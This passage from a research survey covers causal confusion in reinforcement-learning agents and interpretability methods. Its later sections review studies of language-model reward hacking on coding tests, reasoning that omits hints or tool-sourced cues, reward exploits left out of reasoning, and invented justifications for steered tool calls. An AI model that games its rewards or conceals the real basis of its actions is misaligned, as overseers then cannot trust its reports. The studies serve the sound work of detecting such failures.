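Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on two small tasks. In the first, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to their destination. The taxi loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for a pick-up and 20 for a delivery. It observes its two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The researchers added a fifth feature, a description of the passenger that strongly influences where the passenger wants to go. A taxi could use this descriptor as a proxy for the destination and do well until a passenger wanted to go somewhere the descriptor didn't suggest.

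To ensure that the agent would do this, the researchers scrambled the destination feature during training, which left the descriptor as the only useful clue. They then recorded 100 episodes (920 steps) of the agent's play and ran ReCCoVER with k = 3. It found 16 critical states, in which the taxi was about to pick up or drop off a passenger, and tested an average of 8.81 changed versions of each, about 141 in all.

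ReCCoVER flagged four states, one for each possible destination. In each, the taxi had arrived and was about to let the passenger out when the researchers changed the destination. The agent did badly, and the policy trained without the descriptor did much better. ReCCoVER flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't yet matter.

All the flags came from forcing the destination, and none from forcing the descriptor. The direction of cause and effect may explain this. If the descriptor influences the destination, forcing the descriptor can change the destination too, so the two still agree.

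The size of the difference in return is harder to explain from the rewards in the paper. Three steps allow two moves and a drop-off, so the better policy could earn the 20 points only if the new destination was at most two squares away. Otherwise it would lose 3 points, the same as an agent that wasted all three steps. The gap presumably came from a penalty, not listed in the paper, for dropping the passenger off in the wrong place.

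### A car that follows the car ahead

In the second task, the agent drives behind another car towards a traffic light and chooses at each step whether to move or wait. It earns 10 points for crossing the light correctly and 10 for reaching the goal. It loses 10 for crashing or running a red light, either of which ends the episode. The car ahead obeys the light, so an agent can do well by copying that car.

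An agent is sometimes right to copy the car ahead. At a green light, it needs to know what that car is doing so that it doesn't hit it, but at a red light it should stop regardless of what that car does. The same feature is therefore a task cause in one state and a proxy in another, like arm pain in the medical example.

The researchers scrambled the light's colour during training, so that this agent had to rely on the other car. ReCCoVER found two critical states, one at the light and one a step from the goal, and tested an average of 14 changed versions of each, this time for a single step. It flagged the state at the light. When the light was red and the car ahead drove on, the agent followed it through, while a policy without access to the other car's action waited. One step was enough here, because the agent loses 1 point for waiting and 10 for running the light.

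Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) report these results for both tasks, before and after they retrained the agents on the features that ReCCoVER had suggested:

| | Taxi, confused | Taxi, retrained | Traffic, confused | Traffic, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states | 16 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Changed environments per critical state | 8.81 | 8.43 | 14 | 15 |
| States flagged | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### What the retraining shows

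When ReCCoVER flags a state, it also identifies the features used by the policy that did better. A person then has to work out where in the task the agent should switch to those features. Gajcin and Dusparic inspected the flagged environments by hand and concluded that the taxi should ignore the descriptor once the passenger is on board, and that the car should ignore the other car's action at a red light. They then trained new agents with the unwanted features scrambled only in those situations.

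ReCCoVER flagged neither new agent, but this is weak evidence that its advice is useful. The first taxi was confused because the researchers had scrambled the destination, and they repaired it by restoring the destination after pick-up and scrambling the descriptor instead. A failure would have been surprising. ReCCoVER was also the only measure of success. The paper doesn't report how often either taxi delivers its passengers when the descriptor and the destination disagree.

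The traffic result is weaker still. The researchers trained the new agent in a version of the task where the car ahead sometimes runs the red light, so it saw counterexamples that the first agent had never seen. These might have removed the confusion without any advice about features, much as a few misplaced coins did in the coin game. The new agent also had only one critical state, and the researchers don't say which of the original two disappeared. If the remaining state wasn't the one at the light, then ReCCoVER never retested the situation where the first agent had failed.

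### Planted faults and chosen suspects

Because the researchers planted the fault, they knew the right answer and could check whether ReCCoVER found it. Greydanus and colleagues' hint pixels served the same purpose for saliency maps. But these agents relied on a proxy because the task cause had been useless during their training. Neither experiment included an agent that became confused in ordinary training, where it can see both features and may use a mixture of them.

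The researchers also limited the search to policies that would expose the fault they had planted. The taxi task has five features, which give 32 possible subsets, and they used four: all the features, all but the descriptor, all but the destination, and all but those two. In the traffic task they used three of 64, including one without the other car's action and one without the light's colour. They sensibly chose subsets from which a policy could learn at least part of the task, but no comparison policy lacked, for example, the passenger's location. The experiments therefore show that ReCCoVER can confirm a suspicion about a particular feature. Finding a proxy that nobody suspects would require testing many more subsets, and the number of possible subsets doubles with every added feature.

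The comparison was also slightly uneven. In the taxi task, the comparison policies' network had 512 hidden units and a memory of 320,000 past steps, while the agent's had 256 units and 10,000 steps. A larger network with more memory might perform better in a changed state for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. That is unlikely to matter here, given how the agent became confused, but it could matter for an agent with unknown faults. A good control in that case would be the comparison network with every feature visible. Gajcin and Dusparic trained this network but don't report its returns.

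### Unfamiliar inputs

A more general difficulty is that a policy with fewer inputs may do better in a changed state only because fewer of its inputs are unfamiliar. In the toy problem at q = 1, forcing S to 0 while C stays at 1 creates a combination the agent has never encountered. A policy without S as an input receives only C = 1, which it has encountered many times. If the agent's network responds erratically to the new combination, ReCCoVER will flag the agent even if it never learned to use S in place of C. The novelty filter makes this more likely because it selects the states least familiar to the agent.

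Neither experiment tests how serious this problem is. The researchers scrambled the destination in training, so the confused taxi agent had already encountered each kind of passenger with many destinations. The mixed states were therefore familiar to its network, even if they were rare in the play that the researchers recorded afterwards. The same is true of the traffic light's colour. An agent that became confused naturally would not have trained on such mixed states, so its failures would be harder to interpret than those of agents the researchers confused on purpose.

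It would help to examine the agent's actions as well as its reward. A taxi that uses the descriptor should keep trying to let its passenger out where the descriptor indicates, whichever destination the researchers force. A network that has merely broken down would not be expected to behave so consistently. In the traffic task, the agent acted as a follower would, but it had only two actions, so an agent choosing at random would have run the light half the time.

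ReCCoVER also tests too little of an agent's behaviour to show that the agent is free of causal confusion. It would miss a proxy that affects only the route between pick-up and delivery, because those states are not local maxima. It would also miss a mistake whose harmful effects appear after the last of the k steps. If ReCCoVER flags nothing, this shows only that no comparison policy did much better in the states it selected.

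### Later work

Gajcin and Dusparic describe their work as exploratory. They say that using the method beyond small benchmarks would require a way to narrow the search over feature subsets and automation of the steps they did by hand. Their published code covers only the taxi and traffic tasks.

ReCCoVER has had little follow-up. Gajcin (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes it as early doctoral research that preceded a turn to counterfactuals, and Gajcin's finished thesis lists it as exploratory work outside its scope. Saulières places it among 16 methods that group or transform an agent's states to make them readable, and singles it out for doing this to detect causal confusion. Pfrommer and colleagues also intervene on starting states, but to choose which features an imitator should see, before there is a trained policy to test. No other group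 appears to have published a replication of ReCCoVER, or a test of it on a larger task or on an agent whose confusion arose in ordinary training.

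## Reading and editing the network's internal features

ReCCoVER can test only features that someone has already named. A network that learns from pixels forms its own features, and researchers can look for the ones its decisions depend on. They find a part of the network whose activity seems to vary with something in the game and describe what it responds to. They then change that activity and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as they would expect if the description were correct.

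The network's activity consists of numbers called activations, which each layer computes from the previous layer's activations. In a network that processes images, a layer's activations usually form a stack of grids, called channels, that roughly keep the layout of the image. One channel might have high values wherever the image contains a coin.

### Information present and information used

Suppose a network for the toy problem has one internal unit that equals C and another that equals S, and its last layer just copies S. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations, could recover C every time. But forcing the C unit to its other value would never change the action, so the network contains information about C but doesn't use it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that probes are mainly evidence that information is present,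 while interventions on the activations are mainly evidence that behaviour depends on it.

A probe can even be wrong about which features are present. At q = 1, a probe trained to predict C can succeed by reading the S unit in a network that doesn't represent C. Testing the probe on states where C and S differ would reveal the error.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State*, tested separately whether agents trained by reward represent a hidden state and whether they use it. In one task, the agent and a random process build a string of symbols, each controlling about half the steps, and the agent earns a reward if the string ends in 101. To play well, it must keep track of how much of that pattern is already in place. A probe could read this hidden state from the activations far better than chance. Allchin then edited the activations to represent a different state and checked whether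 the agent switched to the action that the new state called for. Across five training runs, the agent switched in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size.

In two of the five runs, the edit worked no better than a random one, although the network may still have used the state in a form that the probe didn't find. The agents' returns would not have revealed any of this. In nine of Allchin's tasks, the agents fell well short of the best possible return, and the probe beat always guessing the most common state by 3 to 65 percentage points.

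*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent's network contained information about its future moves and used it. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes could predict from the agent's activations the direction in which it would later push a box off each square. Probes given the board itself did much worse, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict the pushes. The researchers could also get the agent to follow a different plan by editing its activations to represent that plan.

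### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent trained on the ordinary version of CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. They applied attribution to a hidden layer instead of the screen. If A(x) is the layer's activations for picture x and F computes the agent's value estimate from them, the attribution is

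A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα.

The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, and the results add up to F(A(x)) − F(0). The researchers combined the layer's 32 channels into a few directions and labelled each one based on the patches of screen that activated it most. The labels included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The network had no memory, so the agent kept moving towards the buzzsaw and could not avoid it when it reappeared. The researchers also found that the network once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised its estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. Another time it mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw, which lowered the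 estimate from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's actions.

To test their labels, the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction labelled "buzzsaw", multiplying the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it.

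| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mostly damaged the ability that its label predicted. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise in the last column. An agent that can't see buzzsaws dies from them in 32% of levels (bottom row), more often than the edited agent, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. If such an edit had no effect, that would therefore be only weak evidence that the agent ignored buzzsaws.

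The researchers did not edit the coin direction, which matters most for causal confusion. Their display showed that coins raised the value estimate, but it did not explain the agent's actions. A viewer could easily conclude from it that the agent was pursuing coins, yet when Langosco and colleagues ran the same network on levels with moved coins, it ignored them, just as their own agents did. Hilton and colleagues describe how attribution can also be ambiguous when two features always appear together, as the coin and a long wall do in ordinary levels. If the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, the network could produce that total in every training level by adding 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall.

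### Readable features may need varied training

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in agents trained on many different game levels. They propose a "diversity hypothesis", which holds that varied training data are generally both necessary and sufficient for a network to form interpretable features, and that the variety must be at the same level of abstraction as the features. Consistent with this, CoinRun varies the layout of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns, and the interpretable features were those that located objects.

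They varied the number of training levels and trained two networks at each setting. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features made sense, and the table shows the average results.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. They could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

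If the diversity hypothesis is right, causal confusion will be hard to diagnose by reading features. Agents pick up proxies where training varies too little to separate them from the task cause, and the hypothesis predicts that features will be hard to interpret in those same cases. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and the features behind it responded to irrelevant background objects.

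### A maze agent with two targets

Langosco and colleagues trained one of their maze networks with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested it on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the route forked, with one path leading to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was following neither the cheese nor the corner alone.

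Three distances together predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The effect of the straight-line distance from the fork is surprising, since an efficient agent's success should depend only on the number of steps. But the evidence that this distance matters is weak, because leaving it out lowered accuracy only to 81.7%, while leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered it to 75.9%.

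About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. By looking at images of these activations, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels carry the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, swaps from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the agent's preferred action at the fork in 11% of cases, and swaps from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed it in 40%. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but also something else.

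The researchers could redirect the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one point in channel 55 to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647, the agent has only about a 1% chance of following a ten-step path exactly. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Targets far from the route to the corner were also harder to reach.

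Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the network's activations for a maze with the cheese minus its activations for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, while adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner when added, but subtracting it did not push the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

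These results show that the network located the cheese and that this information affected its actions. The agent failed in some mazes because a separate tendency to move towards the corner was stronger. A report that the agent "uses the cheese" would be correct but would miss the causal confusion.

It is less clear what the edits change. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The channels may only record where the cheese is, while other parts of the network determine whether the agent goes there. Redirecting the agent doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because the agent would go to the edited spot in either case.

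### A label that fits only the training mazes

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines channel 121, in a later layer of the same network. In mazes like those in training, the way to the cheese was almost always up when this channel was highly active, which suggests the label "the cheese is up". That label fits poorly in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the agent still went up about 95% of the time when the channel was highly active but usually missed the cheese.

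Channel 73 did the same for moves to the right. At forks where it was highly active, the agent went right in 98% of mazes of both kinds. In training-like mazes, the path to the right always led to the cheese when the agent took it. In the others, that path led to the cheese in 33% of mazes and to the corner in 65%.

In training, the labels "the cheese is up", "the corner is up" and "go up" nearly always fit the same situations. A person who labels the channel from training examples therefore has the same problem as the network, and can choose a label that is only correlated with the right one. Labels, like policies, need to be tested in changed environments.

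The study also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the agent's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. This result confirms that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but it does not show which label is right, because removing any upward push should help an agent whose target is at the bottom.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, make the network easier to read by changing how it trains. They give every neuron a position on a plane and add a penalty for each connection,

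λ log(1 + (d − 0.95)|w|),

where w is the connection's weight, d is the distance between its two neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The shortest possible connection has d = 1 and the longest about 1.41, so a small weight costs roughly nine times as much on the longest connection as on the shortest. Training also swaps neurons' positions to shorten important connections, and then removes the weakest ones. What remains tends to fall into separate clusters, or modules, which an algorithm finds from the connections and from which neurons are active together.

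In small grid worlds, the modules controlled movement along different axes. To test this, the researchers set every weight in one module to −50 in a task where the agent had to reach one of two keys. Up and down moves fell from 51% of all moves to 2%. Doing the same to the other module cut left and right moves from 49% to 3%. The sparse networks performed somewhat worse than ordinary ones. When modules first appeared, returns had fallen by 0.8% in the key task and by 11% to 12.5% in two tasks with moving obstacles.

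Soligo and colleagues also trained a Pong agent that received six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity. Some of the networks won every point after being pruned from 435 parameters to 37. The connections from the opponent's paddle height remained strong, the same fault that Delfosse and colleagues had found with a decision tree. Soligo and colleagues then trained new agents without that input, and these could still win every point.

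This supports the earlier finding, because a different kind of network on a separate implementation of Pong picked up the same proxy. But the researchers knew what to look for, and they do not report testing the first agents against an opponent that moves differently. The penalty may also have influenced the result. It encourages the network to drop one of two inputs that carry nearly the same information, so a sparse network might rely on the opponent more than an ordinary network would, or ignore it.

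### Sparse autoencoders

In ordinary networks, a single activation usually mixes parts of several features. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rebuilds each list of activations x as a sum of learned directions, of which only a few are active at once, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and αᵢ is the strength of feature i.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, apply this to robots that follow written instructions. They fix a list of concepts beforehand, such as "gripper near the bowl", and name a feature after a concept only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active. The name must also hold on episodes that were not used to choose it. When a feature represents an upcoming movement, they also hold it at a high value while the robot runs. In the OpenVLA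 policy, this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Activating random features at equal strength did not steer the arm.

Such names can distinguish failures that look the same from outside. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the robot may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for closing is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, Ahmed and colleagues diagnose an early decision. However, the method can only name features after concepts on its list, so it can't identify a proxy that nobody listed. Ahmed and colleagues also report that an earlier study classed at most one in ten of its features as general, and that most of the others were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. They attribute this to that study's procedure, but the diversity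 hypothesis would also predict it for policies trained on too little variety.

### Edits outside the normal range

Few studies have edited the internals of a reward-trained agent with a known proxy. Besides the maze work, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines an agent that had to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. With the locks removed, the agent could go straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first in 93% of trials.

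Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key instead in 94% of trials. The study's explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the areas the agent has yet to visit and rise towards zero as it collects each key, so raising them all would imitate a later stage of the game. However, the study acknowledges that the edit might work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. No channel was specific to one target, and sparse autoencoders didn't separate the targets either.

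Another test involved changing one point in one channel at a time. Most edits that redirected the agent needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of those in normal play. Such edits show what the network can be made to do, which may differ from how it decides in the game. Better evidence came from setting activations to zero, a normal value, in the parts of the maze that the agent was meant to avoid. The agent then went to the remaining part in every trial.

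The same concern applies to the weights of −50 in the grid worlds and to the value of 5.5 for channel 55, which Mini and colleagues tuned by hand on one maze. Swapping in activations from another real maze is safer because the network produces each value itself, though the combination may still be new.

Researchers have begun to make such edits to language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming tasks with tests that a wrong program could pass. They found directions in the activations linked to predicting and exploiting what the tests would accept, and removing those directions reduced the cheating. This is reward hacking rather than causal confusion, because the fault was in the reward, but the same technique could be tried on a causally confused agent.

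*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (2026) used a probe to predict when an agent that operates web pages would make up a page element. Steering the network along the probe's direction removed up to 85% of these errors and turned 7% of valid choices into errors. But both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers presented the same list of possible actions in a different text format. The probe had evidently learned something tied to the original format, so probes used to find proxies can also depend on proxies.

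## Stated reasons in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually writes some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. This is the easiest explanation to obtain, and it could reveal a cue that no researcher had thought to test. But the agent can write one reason and act on another, so its stated reasons need testing by intervention, like any other explanation.

### Searching the web to answer a maths question

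*Spurious Tool Use* measured causal confusion in an agent of this kind. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, which usually require a web search, and 500 maths questions, which usually require running Python code. The model could use either tool and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

In each training run, the researchers attached one cue to every question of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: a line naming a web index as the question's source, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction, common in search-based systems, to put the final answer between tags. Three others, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested programming. No cue carried information about whether a tool was necessary.

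The researchers then gave the trained agent each test question with and without the cue and calculated

Δ = (tool-call rate with the cue) − (tool-call rate without it)

for a tool that the question did not require. Since the question stays the same, Δ measures the effect of intervening on the cue. The table shows how agents trained with search cues on factual questions behaved on maths questions. DeepMath is the collection that supplied the maths questions for training, and GSM8K is a separate set of easier ones.

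| Cue and test set | Searches, with cue | Searches, without | Correct, with cue | Correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line, GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Web-index line, DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Reference tag, GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Reference tag, DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Answer-tag instruction, GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
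| Answer-tag instruction, DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

The web-index line raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. An agent can search, ignore what it finds and still solve the problem, so a developer who tracked only final answers would have missed the fault. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, by 11.8 points, but raised the search rate by only 9.5 points, so the extra searches probably don't explain the whole loss.

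Many of these searches therefore barely reduced the training reward, so the reward did little to discourage the shortcut. In the toy problem, copying S loses reward whenever S and C differ, but this agent lost none by searching needlessly if its answer was still right. The needless searches count as mistakes once someone decides that the money or time they use matters.

#### When the shortcut forms

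The programming cues had almost no effect, perhaps because the agent never learned the maths task, as the researchers suggest. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths questions stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers also swapped the cues between the two kinds of question to separate the effect of competence from that of the cue's meaning. The table gives the largest Δ in each case, in percentage points.

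| Type of cue | Attached to factual questions (task learned) | Attached to maths questions (task not learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests searching | 39.2 | 2.2 |
| Suggests programming | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The first column shows extra searches on maths questions, and the second shows extra uses of Python on factual ones. The 5.2 probably doesn't reflect a learned shortcut, because agents trained without any cue reached 5.3. A large effect therefore appeared only when the agent had learned the task and the cue's meaning matched the tool. The evidence about competence is limited because it comes from one task the agent learned and one it didn't, and the two tasks also used different tools. Training the agent until it mastered the maths would be a better test.

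Δ also depended on the strength of the correlation. For the answer-tag instruction, Δ on DeepMath was 21.7 points when the cue always appeared with factual questions, 12.1 at a correlation of 90%, and 11.7 at 80%. At 70% and below, it was never more than 2.1. The drop between 80% and 70% looks like a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run with one cue.

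The researchers removed the shortcut by having a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. With this penalty, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of maths questions, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not fall. The judge added information about the task that the original reward did not contain. The maths results don't measure whether the agents still searched when a factual question required it.

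Agents that store past experience may be more prone to such shortcuts. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) found that memory made agents more accurate on ordinary tasks but more likely to act on spurious patterns when the memory contained them.

### Does the reasoning mention the cue?

*Spurious Tool Use* did not examine whether the agent's written reasoning named the cue. Other researchers have studied disclosure by planting hints in questions. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The disclosure rate is

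(answers that switched to the hint and whose reasoning acknowledges it) / (all answers that switched to the hint).

Comparing the model's answers to the two prompts provides evidence that it relied on the hint, so researchers don't have to infer this from its reasoning. But some answers may change by chance, especially in multiple-choice tests. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly and hints that suggest wrong answers.

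Early results were discouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose an answer favoured by the order of the options in the prompt, but never mentioned the order in their reasoning. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its reasoning looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate value of 0.8.

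Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the models' disclosure rate well below 20%. Rewarding correct answers in training raised the rate at first, but it soon levelled off. Models that had learned to exploit faults in a reward also left this out of their reasoning, even though nobody had trained them to hide it from a monitor. This last result is the closest to causal confusion, because the models had acquired the behaviour in training.

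*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found much more disclosure. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The reasoning contained an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.7% of cases, but in 55.4% of cases the acknowledgement was missing from the answer, which is the part a user would normally read, and appeared only in the reasoning. In 11.8% of cases it appeared in neither. Such studies can differ in their models, hints and standards for an acknowledgement, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that models have improved.

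#### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In their tests on three small models, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the answers that switched, but they argue that other evidence makes this result look less damning.

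They first sampled many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would disclose the hint. For the professor hint, the chance reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples in one model and stayed below 0.5 in the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, it hardly rose with more samples. Even a 13% chance of disclosure per sample would give about an 89% chance of at least one disclosure in 16 samples (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a user who read only one sample would usually not see the hint disclosed.

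Their second argument separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. Let P(h, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, where h indicates whether the prompt contains the hint and c is the reasoning that the model receives. With c₀ for reasoning written without the hint and c₁ for reasoning written with it,

direct effect = P(1, c₀) − P(0, c₀),

indirect effect = P(0, c₁) − P(0, c₀).

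For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three models on every task, even though the reasoning in c₁ never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer and wasn't just added afterwards.

This is a fair reply to the view that written reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it does little for diagnosis. An argument for answer B that never mentions the professor can easily lead a model to B, and a reader still won't learn why the model argued for B. An explanation that omits the proxy hides causal confusion just as well as a false one does. Disclosure was also measured poorly, since the model that judged it had only 36% precision and 31% recall against human labels. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

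Tests that give models hints may also understate how faithful the models' reasoning is on hard tasks. A model that has been given an answer doesn't need to work it out, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether models depend on their reasoning by inserting errors into it and measuring whether the errors affect what follows.

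### Cues that arrive through a tool

Agents get much of their information from tools rather than from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of a cue affects what 15 open-weight models disclose about it. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

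The researchers counted a cue as disclosed only if the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to it, because reasoning can mention a fact without showing that it influenced the answer. In every model, cues from tools were disclosed less often than cues from the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and cues in raw material less often than cues in summaries. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and users in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because more answers followed the user's cue without disclosure.

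Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored between 0.71 and 0.73 at detecting tailored answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer raised the score by at most 0.019 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

Some of the apparent concealment could be coincidence. Each scenario had two opposing preferences, and 43% to 58% of the counted answers matched the preference in the cue. Answers that ignored the cue would also match it about half the time, and their reasoning would be right not to mention it. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but this doesn't prove that the cue determined which side the model took when it was present. If cues from tools had less influence, a larger share of the matches would be coincidental, which would lower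 the disclosure rate. The researchers also wrote the tool calls, so their results concern how models use a tool's output, not why they choose a tool.

### Reasons for a decision made elsewhere

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the choice to call a tool in two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. A probe could predict this choice from a model's activations before it had written any reasoning, scoring above 0.9 on the same scale in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers then calculated

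v = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation when the model later called a tool and μ₋ the average when it didn't. Adding or subtracting a large multiple of v reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. Edits along an unrelated direction reversed none.

In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the edit, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models classified how the reasoning had changed, and they agreed on 58 cases from one benchmark in which the edit had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B justified the call with invented facts or wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it.

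A model can therefore write a fluent justification for an action that has another cause. The evidence that models decide before they reason is weaker. A probe could succeed by recognising prompts that need a tool, even if the model reached its decision later. The researchers also kept applying the edit while the model wrote, so the edit could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision.

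In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the activations of six models to predict whether a tool was necessary, rather than whether the model would call it. The probe scored 0.89 to 0.96, much better than the models' own written reasoning. Using it to control tool calls reduced them by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. So an agent that calls a tool needlessly may still have information in its activations that the call is unnecessary.

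### Explanations that predict behaviour

The most favourable recent evidence comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

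(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

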